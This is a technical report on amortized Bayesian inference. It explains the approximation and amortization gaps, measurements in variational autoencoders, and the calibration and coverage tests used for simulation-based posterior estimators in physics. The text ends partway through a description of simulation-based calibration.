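# Amortization gap and finite-training error in learned posterior estimators

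## Exact posteriors and the networks trained to replace them

A learned posterior estimator is a neural network that approximates the result of Bayesian inference in a single pass. Bayesian inference assigns a prior probability to each hypothesis in a set and revises those probabilities when data arrive. The exact calculation is infeasible except on small problems, so statisticians, physicists and machine-learning researchers train networks to approximate its output. These networks are fast but in practice always somewhat inaccurate, and more training removes only some of the error. The size of the remaining error matters for the Scientist AI, a proposed AI system whose safety would depend on the probabilities that such a network returns.

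### The posterior and the sum beneath it

A jar holds coins, 80% of them fair and 20% with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin, flips it three times and sees three heads. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The product is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 for a fair coin and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for a two-headed coin. The products add up to 0.3, which statisticians call the evidence. It is the probability of three heads under the whole model, before any flips. Dividing each product by the evidence gives the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data, which are 1/3 for fair and 2/3 for two-headed.

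Often we want to predict the next flip rather than identify the coin. The posterior predictive is the probability of an outcome averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. For heads on the fourth flip, it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

With $z$ for a hypothesis, $x$ for the data and $y$ for the answer to a further question:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z)\,p(x\mid z)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_{z'}p(z')\,p(x\mid z'),\qquad p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

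The difficulty is computing the normalizing sum, $p(x)$. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) point out in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that a computer can go through a plain list of hypotheses if the list is not too long. But real hypotheses tend to have parts. A diagnosis that may include or exclude each of 50 diseases is one of 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion, and every further disease doubles the number. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) works through a medical diagnosis network of this kind, for which even a tailored exact algorithm needs time exponential in the number of positive findings. Exact inference in general is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases and few expect one. When the unknowns are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which usually has no exact solution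 if the model contains neural networks.

Even when the exact posterior can't be computed, multiplying the prior by the likelihood for any single hypothesis is easy. Without the sum of these products over all hypotheses to divide by, a person can tell that one hypothesis is twice as probable as another but not whether either is probable.

### Paying for inference in advance

Older methods approximate each posterior from scratch. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), for instance, samples by moving among hypotheses and, given long enough, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability, but it has to be run again for every new dataset. Amortized inference trains one network to approximate all of these posteriors.

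The idea of amortized inference predates the term. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points to the paired generative and recognition networks of 1995, in which one network produces data from hidden causes and the other infers the causes from the data. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman used the phrase "amortized inference" in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013) for algorithms that do computation in advance and then answer a wide range of queries quickly. A year later, the phrase appeared in the title of a cognitive-science paper, Gershman and Goodman's *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2014). *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines it broadly as using earlier solutions, or other advance computation, to solve later inference problems faster. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* also mentions that sharing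 computation across problems makes their answers correlated.

There is more than one way to train such a network. A variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate data such as images from hidden variables, trains its inference network on a bound derived in the next part. Where a simulator is available, a developer can instead draw a hypothesis from the prior, simulate data from it, and score the network by the log probability it gives to that hypothesis after seeing the data. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, state the guarantee behind this method, which is that only the exact posterior achieves the highest possible expected score, so perfect convergence implies correct inference. They add that in practice developers try one architecture after another and end up "satisficing"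 under finite budgets.

### How far apart two distributions are

To say how wrong a network is, one needs a distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a network's distribution $q$ and an exact posterior $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p)=\sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

in units called nats, because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If a network gives the coin a 50% chance of being two-headed, where the posterior gives 2/3, then KL(network, posterior) is 0.059 nats.

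The order of the arguments in the KL divergence can greatly change the result. If a network is certain that the coin is two-headed, KL(network, posterior) is only ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats, but KL(posterior, network) is infinite, because the network gives zero probability to a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1/3. The network also gives zero probability to tails on the next flip, when the correct probability is 1/6. A region of high posterior probability to which the trained network gives almost none is called a missed mode. Variational training uses KL(network, posterior), which penalizes missed modes less than KL(posterior, network) does.

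Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is easier to interpret. It never exceeds 1 and does not depend on the order of the distributions. For the 50% network it is 1/6. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in either order, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but the converse is false. If a network assigns zero probability to an event whose posterior probability is 0.001, and is otherwise right, its total variation error is only 0.001 but KL(posterior, network) is infinite. The total variation error is therefore tiny even if the rare event is the one that matters.

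Neither distance looks computable, since both contain the posterior that nobody has. Variational training gets round this with an identity, which Kim and colleagues derive line by line. By the definition of conditional probability, $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$ for every hypothesis $z$. Take logarithms, average over hypotheses drawn from $q$, then multiply and divide by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm:

$$\begin{aligned}
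\ln p(x)&=\sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(z\mid x)}\\
&=\sum_z q(z)\ln\left(\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{q(z)}{p(z\mid x)}\right)\\
&=\underbrace{\sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}}_{\text{ELBO}}+\underbrace{\sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z\mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q,\,p)}
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because KL divergence is never negative, so the term cannot exceed the log evidence. It contains only the network's probabilities and the products of prior and likelihood, which are easy to compute. The log evidence minus the ELBO equals the KL divergence from the network's answer to the posterior. In the coin example, the log evidence is ln 0.3 = −1.204 and the 50% network has an ELBO of −1.263, so the difference is the same 0.059 as before.

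For a fixed model, raising the ELBO must shrink the KL, so training can proceed without computing either the posterior or the KL. But the same ELBO of −1.263 can come from a mediocre network on data with evidence 0.3 or a perfect network on data with evidence 0.283. A low ELBO during training can therefore reflect either a poor approximation or surprising data.

### The parts of the gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the whole distance, log evidence minus ELBO, the inference gap, and split it. A network normally outputs a distribution of some fixed family, often a bell curve with independent coordinates. Let $q^*$ be the member of that family that comes closest to the posterior for one particular input. Then

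$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q,p)}_{\text{inference gap}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap is the error that remains even with the best member of the family. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit a posterior with two peaks. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one network to select the member for every input, instead of optimizing separately for each input to find $q^*$. Cremer and colleagues ran the separate optimizations on image models and found that the amortization gap was at least comparable to the approximation gap, and often much larger.

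The amortization gap has its own causes, which can be separated with a hypothetical example. A network receives two inputs equally often. The exact posterior probability of a binary hypothesis is 0.9 for one input and 0.2 for the other, but the network, for whatever reason, can output only one number for both.

The best single number under KL(network, posterior) is the probability whose odds are the geometric mean of the two posterior odds. Those odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, so their geometric mean is 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.6. Suppose training stops early, when the network's output is 0.8.

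| Network output | KL where posterior is 0.9 | KL where posterior is 0.2 | Mean KL | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (best single number) | 0.3112 | 0.3819 | 0.3466 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 (where training stopped) | 0.0444 | 0.8318 | 0.4381 | 0.35 |

The approximation gap is 0 because the family contains every probability from 0 to 1, including the exact posteriors, 0.9 and 0.2. Using one number for both adds 0.3466 nats of error, and stopping training early adds another 0.0915. The total of 0.4381 nats is all amortization gap, and further training of this network can remove only about a fifth of it.

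The table holds two warnings. Stopping early made one input's answer better, from 0.3112 to 0.0444, while more than doubling the error on the other, so an examiner who happened to test the lucky input would prefer the unfinished network. And mean total variation does not register the difference at all. It is 0.35 for any output between 0.2 and 0.9. (With KL in the other order the best single number would be the plain average, 0.55, so even "fully trained" depends on the choice of loss.)

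Researchers name these parts differently. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, study networks that fit models of how individual patients respond to drugs. They use "amortization gap" only for the capacity part (0.3466 in the example) and call the other part (0.0915) an "optimization gap". In this report, the amortization gap includes both parts, as in Cremer and colleagues' definition. Finite-training error is the part of the gap that remains because training stopped before the optimum or never covered some inputs or hypotheses.

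A network's capacity depends on more than its number of weights. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) studies networks that receive only some of the data on which the posterior depends. Inputs that differ only in the missing data must share one compromise answer, as in the table, and neither a richer family nor a bigger network helps. In *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026), the network averages its representations of the $n$ observed points, which makes part of its amortization gap shrink only in proportion to $1/n$. Pooling products of features as well improves this rate to $1/n^2$. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) shows that for some models no inference network can close the gap, however expressive.

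*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive network overfits its training inputs and does worse on new ones. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) estimates this extra error by finding the optimal approximate posterior for each test input and comparing it with the network's output.

Optimization can also remain unfinished because training gets stuck, which is worse than stopping too early. Olischläger and colleagues describe estimators in which a summary network condenses the data into a few numbers and an inference network turns those numbers into a distribution. If, at some point in training, the summary carries no information about one of the unknowns, the inference network learns to ignore the numbers that should describe it and returns the prior for that unknown. The training signal that could correct the summary network depends on the inference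 network's sensitivity to those numbers, which is now close to zero. Training therefore escapes this state slowly or not at all, and a developer who sees the loss level off could easily mistake it for convergence.

Convergence proofs tend to assume that such difficulties don't arise. Rohleff and Schropp prove that their basic algorithm converges under conditions that include the network's error shrinking from round to round. They note that the usual implementation, with a fixed number of training steps per round, does not meet this condition. For that case they prove a weaker result, an upper bound on the remaining error that is proportional to the network's persistent error. The first theorem is asymptotic, so it describes the limit as resources grow but gives no guarantee at any particular stopping point.

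### A wrong model is a different fault

The errors described so far are distances from the exact posterior, but the exact posterior can also be wrong because of misspecification, meaning a wrong prior or likelihood. Suppose half the coins in the jar are two-headed, not 20% as assumed. After three heads, the correct probability that the coin is two-headed is 8/9, but exact inference from the 20% prior gives 2/3. A perfectly trained network would also give 2/3, so more training cannot correct this error.

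The two faults can cancel. A badly trained network that outputs 0.8 is further from the posterior than a perfectly trained one, but closer to the truth. So a network's record against real outcomes does not show whether its inference gap is small or large.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, study networks that read a whole table of data and output a posterior predictive. They split a deployed network's excess error into a context error, which even exact inference has because the data are finite, a prior error, and an amortization error, which is the average KL(posterior predictive, network). Training controls only the amortization error. In practice, the prior and amortization errors are harder to separate. If real tasks fall mostly where the network is poor, a mismatch between prior and world increases the error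 caused by an existing amortization gap. For tasks to which the prior gives probability zero, the gap is undefined because there is no posterior predictive to compare with. Some methods address prior mismatch and the amortization gap together. For example, *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) weights the training simulations according to the observed data and includes a bound on the amortization gap under that weighting.

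### Who can measure it

Measuring the gap requires a reference. Hülskamp and colleagues built one by taking a realistic prior and replacing the rule that labels the data with a small random neural network, which made it feasible to run 24 Markov chains for each task. The network they had trained on this prior came very close to the reference. It deviated mostly on datasets that are rare under the prior, which contribute little to the training loss. This is encouraging, but the reference was itself a finite MCMC run, and they could compute it only because they chose a prior that allowed it. Nobody can compute such a reference for the priors behind current production models.

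Without a reference posterior, researchers fall back on training several networks independently and comparing them. The networks' average error is exactly the sum of a part that averaging their outputs would remove, which shows up as disagreement, and a part they all share, which comparing them cannot reveal. With more training data, the error from finite data fell about as fast as theory predicts. Disagreement fell quickly at first and then flattened. In one small model, the share of predictions on which the networks differed fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% beyond roughly 10,000 training datasets. The shared part can be the larger one. In the worked example, two copies of the network trained to the optimum would both output 0.6, so they would agree perfectly even though each would be 0.3466 nats from the posterior.

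Even this partial check requires retraining the network. A developer can do that, or can continue training and see whether the answers change. A regulator, auditor or customer receives only the frozen weights, or perhaps only the network's answers, and a proof about what further computation would achieve does not describe that frozen network. It is therefore unclear who can know the size of the gap once the weights are frozen.

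## Image autoencoders: the gap measured input by input

Researchers first named and measured the amortization gap in variational autoencoders trained on images. The hypotheses in these models are the hidden causes that could have produced a given image. The models of 2018 were small enough that researchers could search at length for the best approximate posterior for a single image and compare it with the one the network produced instantly.

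### Two networks trained together

A variational autoencoder has two networks, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. For black-and-white images, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white. The hidden numbers have a fixed prior, usually an independent standard normal distribution for each, so the prior and the decoder define an exact posterior over the hidden numbers for every image. The encoder is the learned posterior estimator, which takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden number.

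Both networks start untrained. At each step, the computer draws hidden numbers from the encoder's distribution for a training image and adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO, which here takes the form

$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\ln p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z),\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the image, averaged over hidden numbers drawn from the encoder's distribution $q$. The second is a penalty for the difference between $q$ and the prior.

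The posterior was fixed in the coin example, but in an autoencoder it depends on the decoder, which changes at every training step. Training can therefore raise the ELBO by making the images more probable, by making the encoder more accurate, or by changing the decoder so that its posteriors are easier to approximate.

### The 2018 measurements

Cremer and colleagues used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a simplified CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, with each colour channel of each pixel either on or off). The encoders for digits and clothing each had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the encoder for photographs had three convolutional layers. Each model had 50 latent variables.

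To find the best bell curve for an image, they ignored the encoder and started from the prior, with every mean at 0 and every variance at 1. They then adjusted the means and variances by gradient steps to raise the ELBO for that image alone. After every 100 steps, they compared the average ELBO over those steps with the best average so far, and they stopped after ten comparisons in a row without improvement. Because this took a lot of computation, they did it for only 1,000 training images of digits, 1,000 of clothing and 100 photographs.

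The log evidence is harder to obtain, and the researchers estimated it in two ways. One method draws 5,000 samples from the approximate posterior and averages the ratio of $p(x,z)$ to $q(z)$. This estimate can be badly wrong if $q$ has missed a mode. The other method, annealed importance sampling, does not use the encoder. It runs 100 separate chains, each of which draws hidden numbers from the prior and moves them through 10,000 intermediate distributions towards the posterior. Each chain produces a weight, and the average of the weights estimates the evidence. Both methods tend to give values that are too low, so the researchers kept the higher one.

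The annealing method was checked on images generated by the decoder. The hidden numbers that produced such an image are an exact draw from its posterior, and chains run backwards from that draw give an upper bound on the log evidence. The upper and lower bounds were within 0.1 nats of each other for digits and clothing and within 1 nat for photographs. This strongly supports the estimates, provided that generated images resemble real ones.

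The results for encoders that output independent bell curves, in nats per training image, were:

| Images | Log evidence | ELBO, best bell curve | ELBO, encoder | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | −89.80 | −91.23 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | −97.47 | −100.53 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Photographs | −816.90 | −831.65 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap made up 48% of the inference gap for digits, 58% for clothing and 72% for photographs. Its measurement is more reliable than that of the approximation gap, because it is the difference between two ELBOs and does not depend on the estimated log evidence. If the separate optimization for an image stopped too early, the true amortization gap is larger than the value in the table and the true approximation gap is smaller.

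The smallest of these gaps, the inference gap of 2.77 nats for digits, is still large as a distance between distributions. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats. The averages also don't show how the encoder does on individual images. Cremer and colleagues used a separate model with only two hidden numbers, few enough to plot the posteriors, and picked out a training digit for which the encoder's bell curve barely overlapped the exact posterior. A single bell curve fitted to that digit alone did much better.

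A more flexible family passes samples from a bell curve through a series of learned, invertible transformations. For photographs, training with this family cut the approximation gap from 14.75 to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was 42.12 nats, so nearly all the remaining error came from amortization. Enlarging the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap of the bell-curve models from 1.34 to 1.11 nats for digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 for clothing.

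These measurements come from networks that are tiny by today's standards, and they do not predict the gap of any current system. The method remains more useful than the measurements. It works because the decoder gives a computable likelihood for any proposed hidden numbers, and because the models were small enough to allow thousands of optimization steps per image. It was already near its limits in 2018, when the researchers simplified the CIFAR-10 photographs because they could not validate their estimates of the log evidence on the originals in any reasonable time.

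### Decoders with easier posteriors

Joint training also changes the posterior, so a small gap does not necessarily mean a good encoder. Cremer and colleagues tested this by fitting the best independent Gaussians to the posteriors of two kinds of model. For digits, the best fit was 1.43 nats from the posterior when the model had been trained with Gaussians and 24.60 nats away when it had been trained with the flexible family. For clothing, the distances were 3.06 and 35.05 nats. A decoder trained with a simple family therefore ends up with posteriors that a simple family can fit.

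This experiment concerns the family of distributions, not weaknesses of the encoder. *Amortized Inference Regularization* gives the argument for the encoder by rewriting the training objective from the decoder's side:

$$\max_{\text{decoder}}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ln p(x)\big]}_{\text{fit to the images}}-\underbrace{\min_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,p(z\mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{penalty}}\Big)$$

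Here $f$ ranges over all the functions that the encoder can represent, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over training images. The penalty is the inference gap of the best available encoder. Any posterior that the encoder cannot reproduce adds to the penalty, whether the family or the encoder's limited capacity prevents it. In the extreme case, the decoder ignores the hidden numbers, so the posterior for every image is the prior, and an encoder that always returns the prior has a gap of zero. Such a model has perfect inference, but its hidden numbers contain no information about the image.

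A milder version appears in the 2018 results. Cremer and colleagues normally gave less weight early in training to the term that rewards spread-out answers, which helps to prevent this collapse. When they trained without this reduction, the inference gap for clothing images fell from 7.28 to 4.34 nats, but the log evidence also fell, from −97.47 to −102.56. The model with the smaller inference gap therefore described the images worse.

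Holding the decoder fixed makes it fair to compare encoders, because they all approximate the same posteriors. In one experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder on images of digits, kept its decoder, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with Gaussian approximations, and 13.10 and 12.86 nats with the two more flexible families they tried, while the approximation gap fell by less than 2 nats. The flexible families' extra parameters mostly compensated for the encoder's small size. Both gaps are well defined, but changing the family can affect both.

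### Images the encoder has not seen

The gaps so far are for training images, but users of a posterior estimator mostly care about new inputs. Cremer and colleagues tracked both gaps while training on 50,000 clothing images, measuring them on 100 training images and 100 held-out ones. The approximation gap was about the same on both sets, so the exact posteriors of new images were no harder to fit. The amortization gap grew on the held-out images because the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. On held-out images, a model with a larger encoder and one with a flexible family reached similar log evidence, but the model with the larger encoder had a much lower ELBO.

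In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, the inference gap on held-out digits was 8.54 nats for an encoder with two layers of 300 units and 11.32 nats for one with three layers of 1,000 units. The two papers agree that excess capacity makes inference worse on new images, but they differ over whether it also harms the decoder. Cremer and colleagues saw no harm to the held-out log evidence, while in the later paper the larger encoder lowered it by 0.50 to 0.77 nats, depending on the training objective. (The paper puts the harm at over 1 nat, but this holds only in comparison with its best regularized models.) An effect of this size could easily be absent from another set of models, so the results may not conflict.

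The paper's remedy is to restrict the encoder. One method adds random noise to the image before encoding it, but still scores the output against the posterior for the clean image. This forces the encoder to produce similar outputs for similar images. On held-out digits, the method reduced the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats and raised the log evidence by about half a nat, so the model did not get worse as the gap shrank. But on OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters, the log evidence improved by 1 nat while the gap rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. Too much noise is also harmful, because in the limit the encoder produces the same output for every image.

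When the training set is small enough to overfit, a developer who reports a larger network's training gap may be claiming an improvement that the network's users will not get.

### Refining each answer at run time

Separate optimization finds better answers than the encoder, so an obvious fix is to combine the two. The encoder proposes a mean and variance for each hidden number, and a few gradient steps on the ELBO for that input then improve them. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) describe three versions of this hybrid in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*. In the simplest, the encoder trains as usual, but the decoder trains on the refined answers. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also passes the training signal back through the refinement steps, so the encoder learns to give good starting points. *Iterative Amortized Inference*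 (2018) replaces the plain gradient steps with a network that takes the current answer and its gradient and outputs the next answer.

Each gradient step of refinement produces an intermediate distribution $q(z)$, and a sample from it gives an importance weight, $p(x,z)/q(z)$. The earlier methods use only the last weight, but Shu and colleagues average all of them to get a tighter bound on the log evidence. They report that models trained this way consistently did better than models trained with ordinary refinement.

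Refinement can gain at most the amortization gap, and only if the optimization runs to completion. For the training images in the table, the gap is 1.34 nats for digits, 4.22 for clothing and 37.47 for photographs. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, 5,000 samples from a partially refined distribution estimated the log evidence better than 100,000 samples from the encoder's own distribution. Extra computation therefore helped far more when it was used to improve the distribution than to draw more samples.

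Refinement sacrifices the speed that people use amortization for, since each step requires another evaluation of the decoder and its gradient. The evaluations in *Amortized Inference Regularization* used 3,000 such steps for each test image. (The Scientist AI proposal also relies on extra computation at run time, though of a different kind.) Refinement is also local. If a posterior has two well-separated peaks and the encoder has placed its bell curve on the smaller one, gradient steps will usually fit that peak more closely and still miss the larger one.

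### When amortization loses nothing

Some models need no repair, because a single network can match separate optimization exactly. *Amortized Variational Inference*, by Margossian and Blei, works out which ones. Let $x_n$ be the $n$-th observation in a dataset and $\nu_n^*$ the parameters, such as a mean and variance, that separate optimization would choose for it. Amortization loses nothing if the network computes a function $f$ with

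$$f(x_n)=\nu_n^*\quad\text{for every } n$$

No such function exists if two identical observations need different answers. If one exists, the network must be expressive enough to represent it, and training must find it.

Margossian and Blei prove that the function always exists for what they call simple hierarchical models, in which each observation has its own hidden variables and observations are connected only through shared parameters. For example, suppose each observation is the sum of a shared unknown $\theta$, a hidden number $z_n$ with a standard normal prior, and noise with variance 1. The best mean for $z_n$ is then $(x_n-\bar{x})/2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all the observations. If that average is 4, an observation of 6 gets a mean of 1 wherever it occurs in the dataset. The rest of the data affects every mean in the same way, through $\bar{x}$, so a single straight line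 gives the best mean for every observation, however large the dataset.

Variational autoencoders belong to this class, but hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the one before, do not. Identical observations in a sequence can need different answers because their neighbours differ, and in general the network needs the entire sequence as input. One intermediate case was a time series in which each hidden variable depended on the previous observation. A network with layers only 4 units wide matched separate optimization when it received both the current and the previous observation, but a network 20 units wide fell short when it received only the current one. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* lists published sequence models whose networks receive too little input.

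Except in edge cases, the theorem's converse also holds. If a pattern of dependencies guarantees a suitable function for every model with that pattern, those models are simple hierarchical ones.

The gap that Cremer and colleagues found is not inevitable for autoencoders. On 10,000 clothing images, Margossian and Blei found that an encoder with hidden layers at least 64 units wide reached the same ELBO as separate optimization. Cremer and colleagues measured a gap of 4.22 nats for an encoder 200 units wide, but the two studies' models differ in several ways, and so do their benchmarks. Cremer and colleagues fixed the decoder and optimized each image until progress stopped. Margossian and Blei trained the separately optimized version alongside its own decoder for 5,000 passes through the data. They say they cannot guarantee that any of their runs converged, so the ELBOs could be equal even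 if the optima differ.

The result is also limited to the amortization gap, so an encoder that satisfies the condition perfectly still has the whole approximation gap. The ideal function depends on the dataset, as the average $\bar{x}$ does in the example, and Margossian and Blei leave open how accurate it is on new observations. Training may not find a good function even if one exists. In one of their nonlinear examples, runs from some random starting points had not converged after 20,000 steps.

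They suggest testing a trained network informally by running a few steps of separate optimization from its outputs and checking whether the ELBO improves. An improvement shows that the outputs were not the best available, but a lack of improvement proves little, because progress on a difficult problem may take many steps.

### What a persistent gap does to the learned model

A gap that never closes also distorts whatever is learned from the encoder's answers. The bound that Rohleff and Schropp prove for imperfectly trained encoders limits this distortion. In their drug models, the encoder estimates each patient's individual parameters and the algorithm uses those estimates to update parameters for the whole population. Near its peak the ELBO behaves like a parabola. An encoder whose output is a distance $\delta$ from the best output therefore loses an amount of ELBO proportional to $\delta^2$,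 within fixed limits. The bound limits the leftover slope of the population objective, which would be zero at an optimum, to a constant times $\delta$. Together these give

$$\text{leftover slope}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\sqrt{\text{persistent gap}}$$

where the persistent gap is the amortization gap that remains however long training runs. The square root makes small gaps more costly than they look. Reducing the gap to a quarter of its size only halves the bound. The theorem establishes that the constant is finite but not what it is, so nobody can read off an error in a particular drug parameter from a measured gap. The proof also relies on the structure of these drug models and does not extend to the neural decoders of image autoencoders.

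One illustration of the theory uses measurements of the drug theophylline in 12 patients, a problem small enough that the best answers can be computed almost exactly. The approximation gap was only 0.06 nats. The remaining gap was 3.16 nats with an encoder, and still 2.49 nats when each patient's parameters were optimized separately with the same number of steps per round. These are single runs that ended at slightly different population parameters, but they suggest that most of the error came from unfinished optimization and much less from sharing one network. The encoder levelled off after about 70 rounds, compared with 160 for separate optimization, because every update to its shared weights improved the answers for all patients.

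Rohleff and Schropp then correct for the encoder's error without retraining it. They draw $K$ samples for each patient from a heavier-tailed version of the encoder's distribution and weight each sample by its prior times its likelihood, divided by its probability of being drawn. The bound on the leftover slope then shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, however well or badly the encoder was trained. The encoder's quality still affects the constant, since a poor encoder gives most of the weight to a few samples. With $K=10$, the slope of the log-likelihood fell from 3.5 to 0.25, although the encoder was still about 2 nats from the best answers. Computing the weights, like every measurement in the 2018 study, requires evaluating the likelihood of the data under any proposed hypothesis.

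## Posterior estimators in physics and the tests they can pass while wrong

Physicists often have a simulator, a program that takes the parameters of a theory and produces the kind of data an experiment would record. The hypotheses are parameter values, such as the masses of two colliding black holes. For many simulators nobody can calculate the likelihood, because that would mean summing over every random path by which the program could have produced the data. The measurements and repairs for image autoencoders all need a likelihood, so they cannot be used here. Physicists instead train networks on the simulator's output and test them on more of it. A network can pass the most common of these tests without having learned anything from the data.

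### Learning a posterior from simulations

In neural posterior estimation, the simulator-based training mentioned earlier, the developer draws parameters $z$ from the prior, simulates data $x$ from them, and trains the network's distribution $q$ with the loss $-\ln q(z\mid x)$.

The exact posterior does not appear in this loss, but minimizing the loss leads to it. Drawing parameters and then simulating data gives the same mix of pairs as drawing the data first and then drawing parameters from the exact posterior for those data. The expected loss can therefore be rewritten as

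$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[-\ln q(z\mid x)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_z p(z\mid x)\ln\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}\Big]}_{\text{average KL(posterior, network)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_z p(z\mid x)\ln\frac{1}{p(z\mid x)}\Big]}_{\text{average entropy of the posterior}}$$

The entropy measures how uncertain the correct answer is and does not depend on the network. The loss is lowest when the network matches the posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce.

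In practice the developer does not know the average entropy of the exact posterior, so the loss does not show how far the network is from the optimum. In the coin example, a single tails proves the coin is fair, and after three heads the probability that it is two-headed is 2/3. Three heads come up 30% of the time, so the average entropy is 0.191 nats. A network that outputs 50% after three heads but is otherwise correct has an expected loss of 0.208 nats. A developer who saw that loss would need the exact posterior to know that 0.191 was possible.

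The KL term is also an average over simulated data, so rare data contribute little to it. If one simulation in 10,000 contains an unusual signal and the network is off by 6 nats on every such simulation, the expected loss rises by 0.0006 nats.

Because the loss contains KL(posterior, network), it penalizes missed modes more heavily than variational training does. One might expect the resulting errors to be conservative, making the posteriors too broad.

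### Overconfident posteriors

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, checked this by measuring expected coverage, which requires only the simulator and the network. They drew parameters from the prior, simulated data, and found the smallest region of parameter values that held, say, 90% of the network's probability. Then they checked whether the region contained the parameters used to simulate the data. Over thousands of simulations, a calibrated network's 90% regions contain the true parameters 90% of the time. An overconfident network's regions are too small and contain them less often, while a conservative network's regions contain them more often.

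The seven benchmark problems were an artificial problem, particle collisions, an epidemic on a grid, a queue, predator and prey populations, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves. Training budgets ran from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each budget, the researchers trained five networks for 100 passes through the data and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. The methods were neural posterior estimation, one other amortized method, and five methods that are run separately on each dataset.

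Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst with few simulations, but running many did not reliably prevent it. Amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the others. Averaging the outputs of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently raised coverage, though sometimes not enough. The problems had at most three unknown parameters, because the computation needed to find the regions grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse behaviour on larger problems.

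Amortization makes this kind of testing practical. A trained network can process thousands of test datasets, whereas the non-amortized methods had to repeat their whole procedure for each of 300. Evaluating an amortized method took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized one. Testing an amortized method also checks the network that people will use, rather than only a procedure.

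Hermans and colleagues argue that coverage matters more to scientists than closeness to the exact posterior. They show two approximations, one too narrow and one too broad, that are equally good by a standard measure of distance. The narrow one could lead a physicist to rule out a correct theory, while the broad one would only fail to rule out some wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits this study in one chapter, calls perfect approximation unfeasible and avoiding overconfidence a more realistic goal.

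This argument works for excluding hypotheses, but not for every use of a posterior. Suppose an engineer shuts down a machine whenever the probability of a dangerous fault exceeds 20%. If the exact posterior probability is 40%, but the network spreads probability over so many possible causes that it assigns this fault only 10%, the engineer leaves the machine running.

### Passing without looking at the data

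A related test checks the whole shape of the distribution instead of one region at a time. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure for a single parameter as follows:

1. Draw a true value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Draw a fixed number of values, such as 99, from the posterior that the algorithm computes for those data.
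3. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the true value. This count, the rank, is between 0 and 99.
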